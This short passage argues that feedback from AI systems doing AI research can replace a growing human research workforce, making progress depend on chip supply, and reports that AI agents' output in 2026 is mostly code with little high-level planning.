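Feedback from AI systems' contribution to AI research can make a growing human workforce unnecessary even if it is too weak for progress to speed up on its own, a case that the debate over intelligence explosions tends to obscure. Progress would then depend on a growing supply of chips, which is easier to arrange than a research staff that doubles every few years, at least until electricity or money runs short.

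But AI can take the place of a growing workforce only if it can do all of the research, or a share that keeps rising towards all of it. If some fixed share always needs people, Tadepalli's limit on output is proportional to the number of people, and the field eventually has to hire again. The leading developers were still expanding their staff quickly in 2025.

High-level planning is the research work that AI agents do least, and Solomonoff thought too few people were doing it. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research activity and found that code made up the largest part in January 2026. Help with technical problems and monitoring of experiments have grown since, while high-level planning was still a minimal share in August. That share understates planning's importance because a plan takes fewer words than a program, but OpenAI says people still decide which ideas to pursue.
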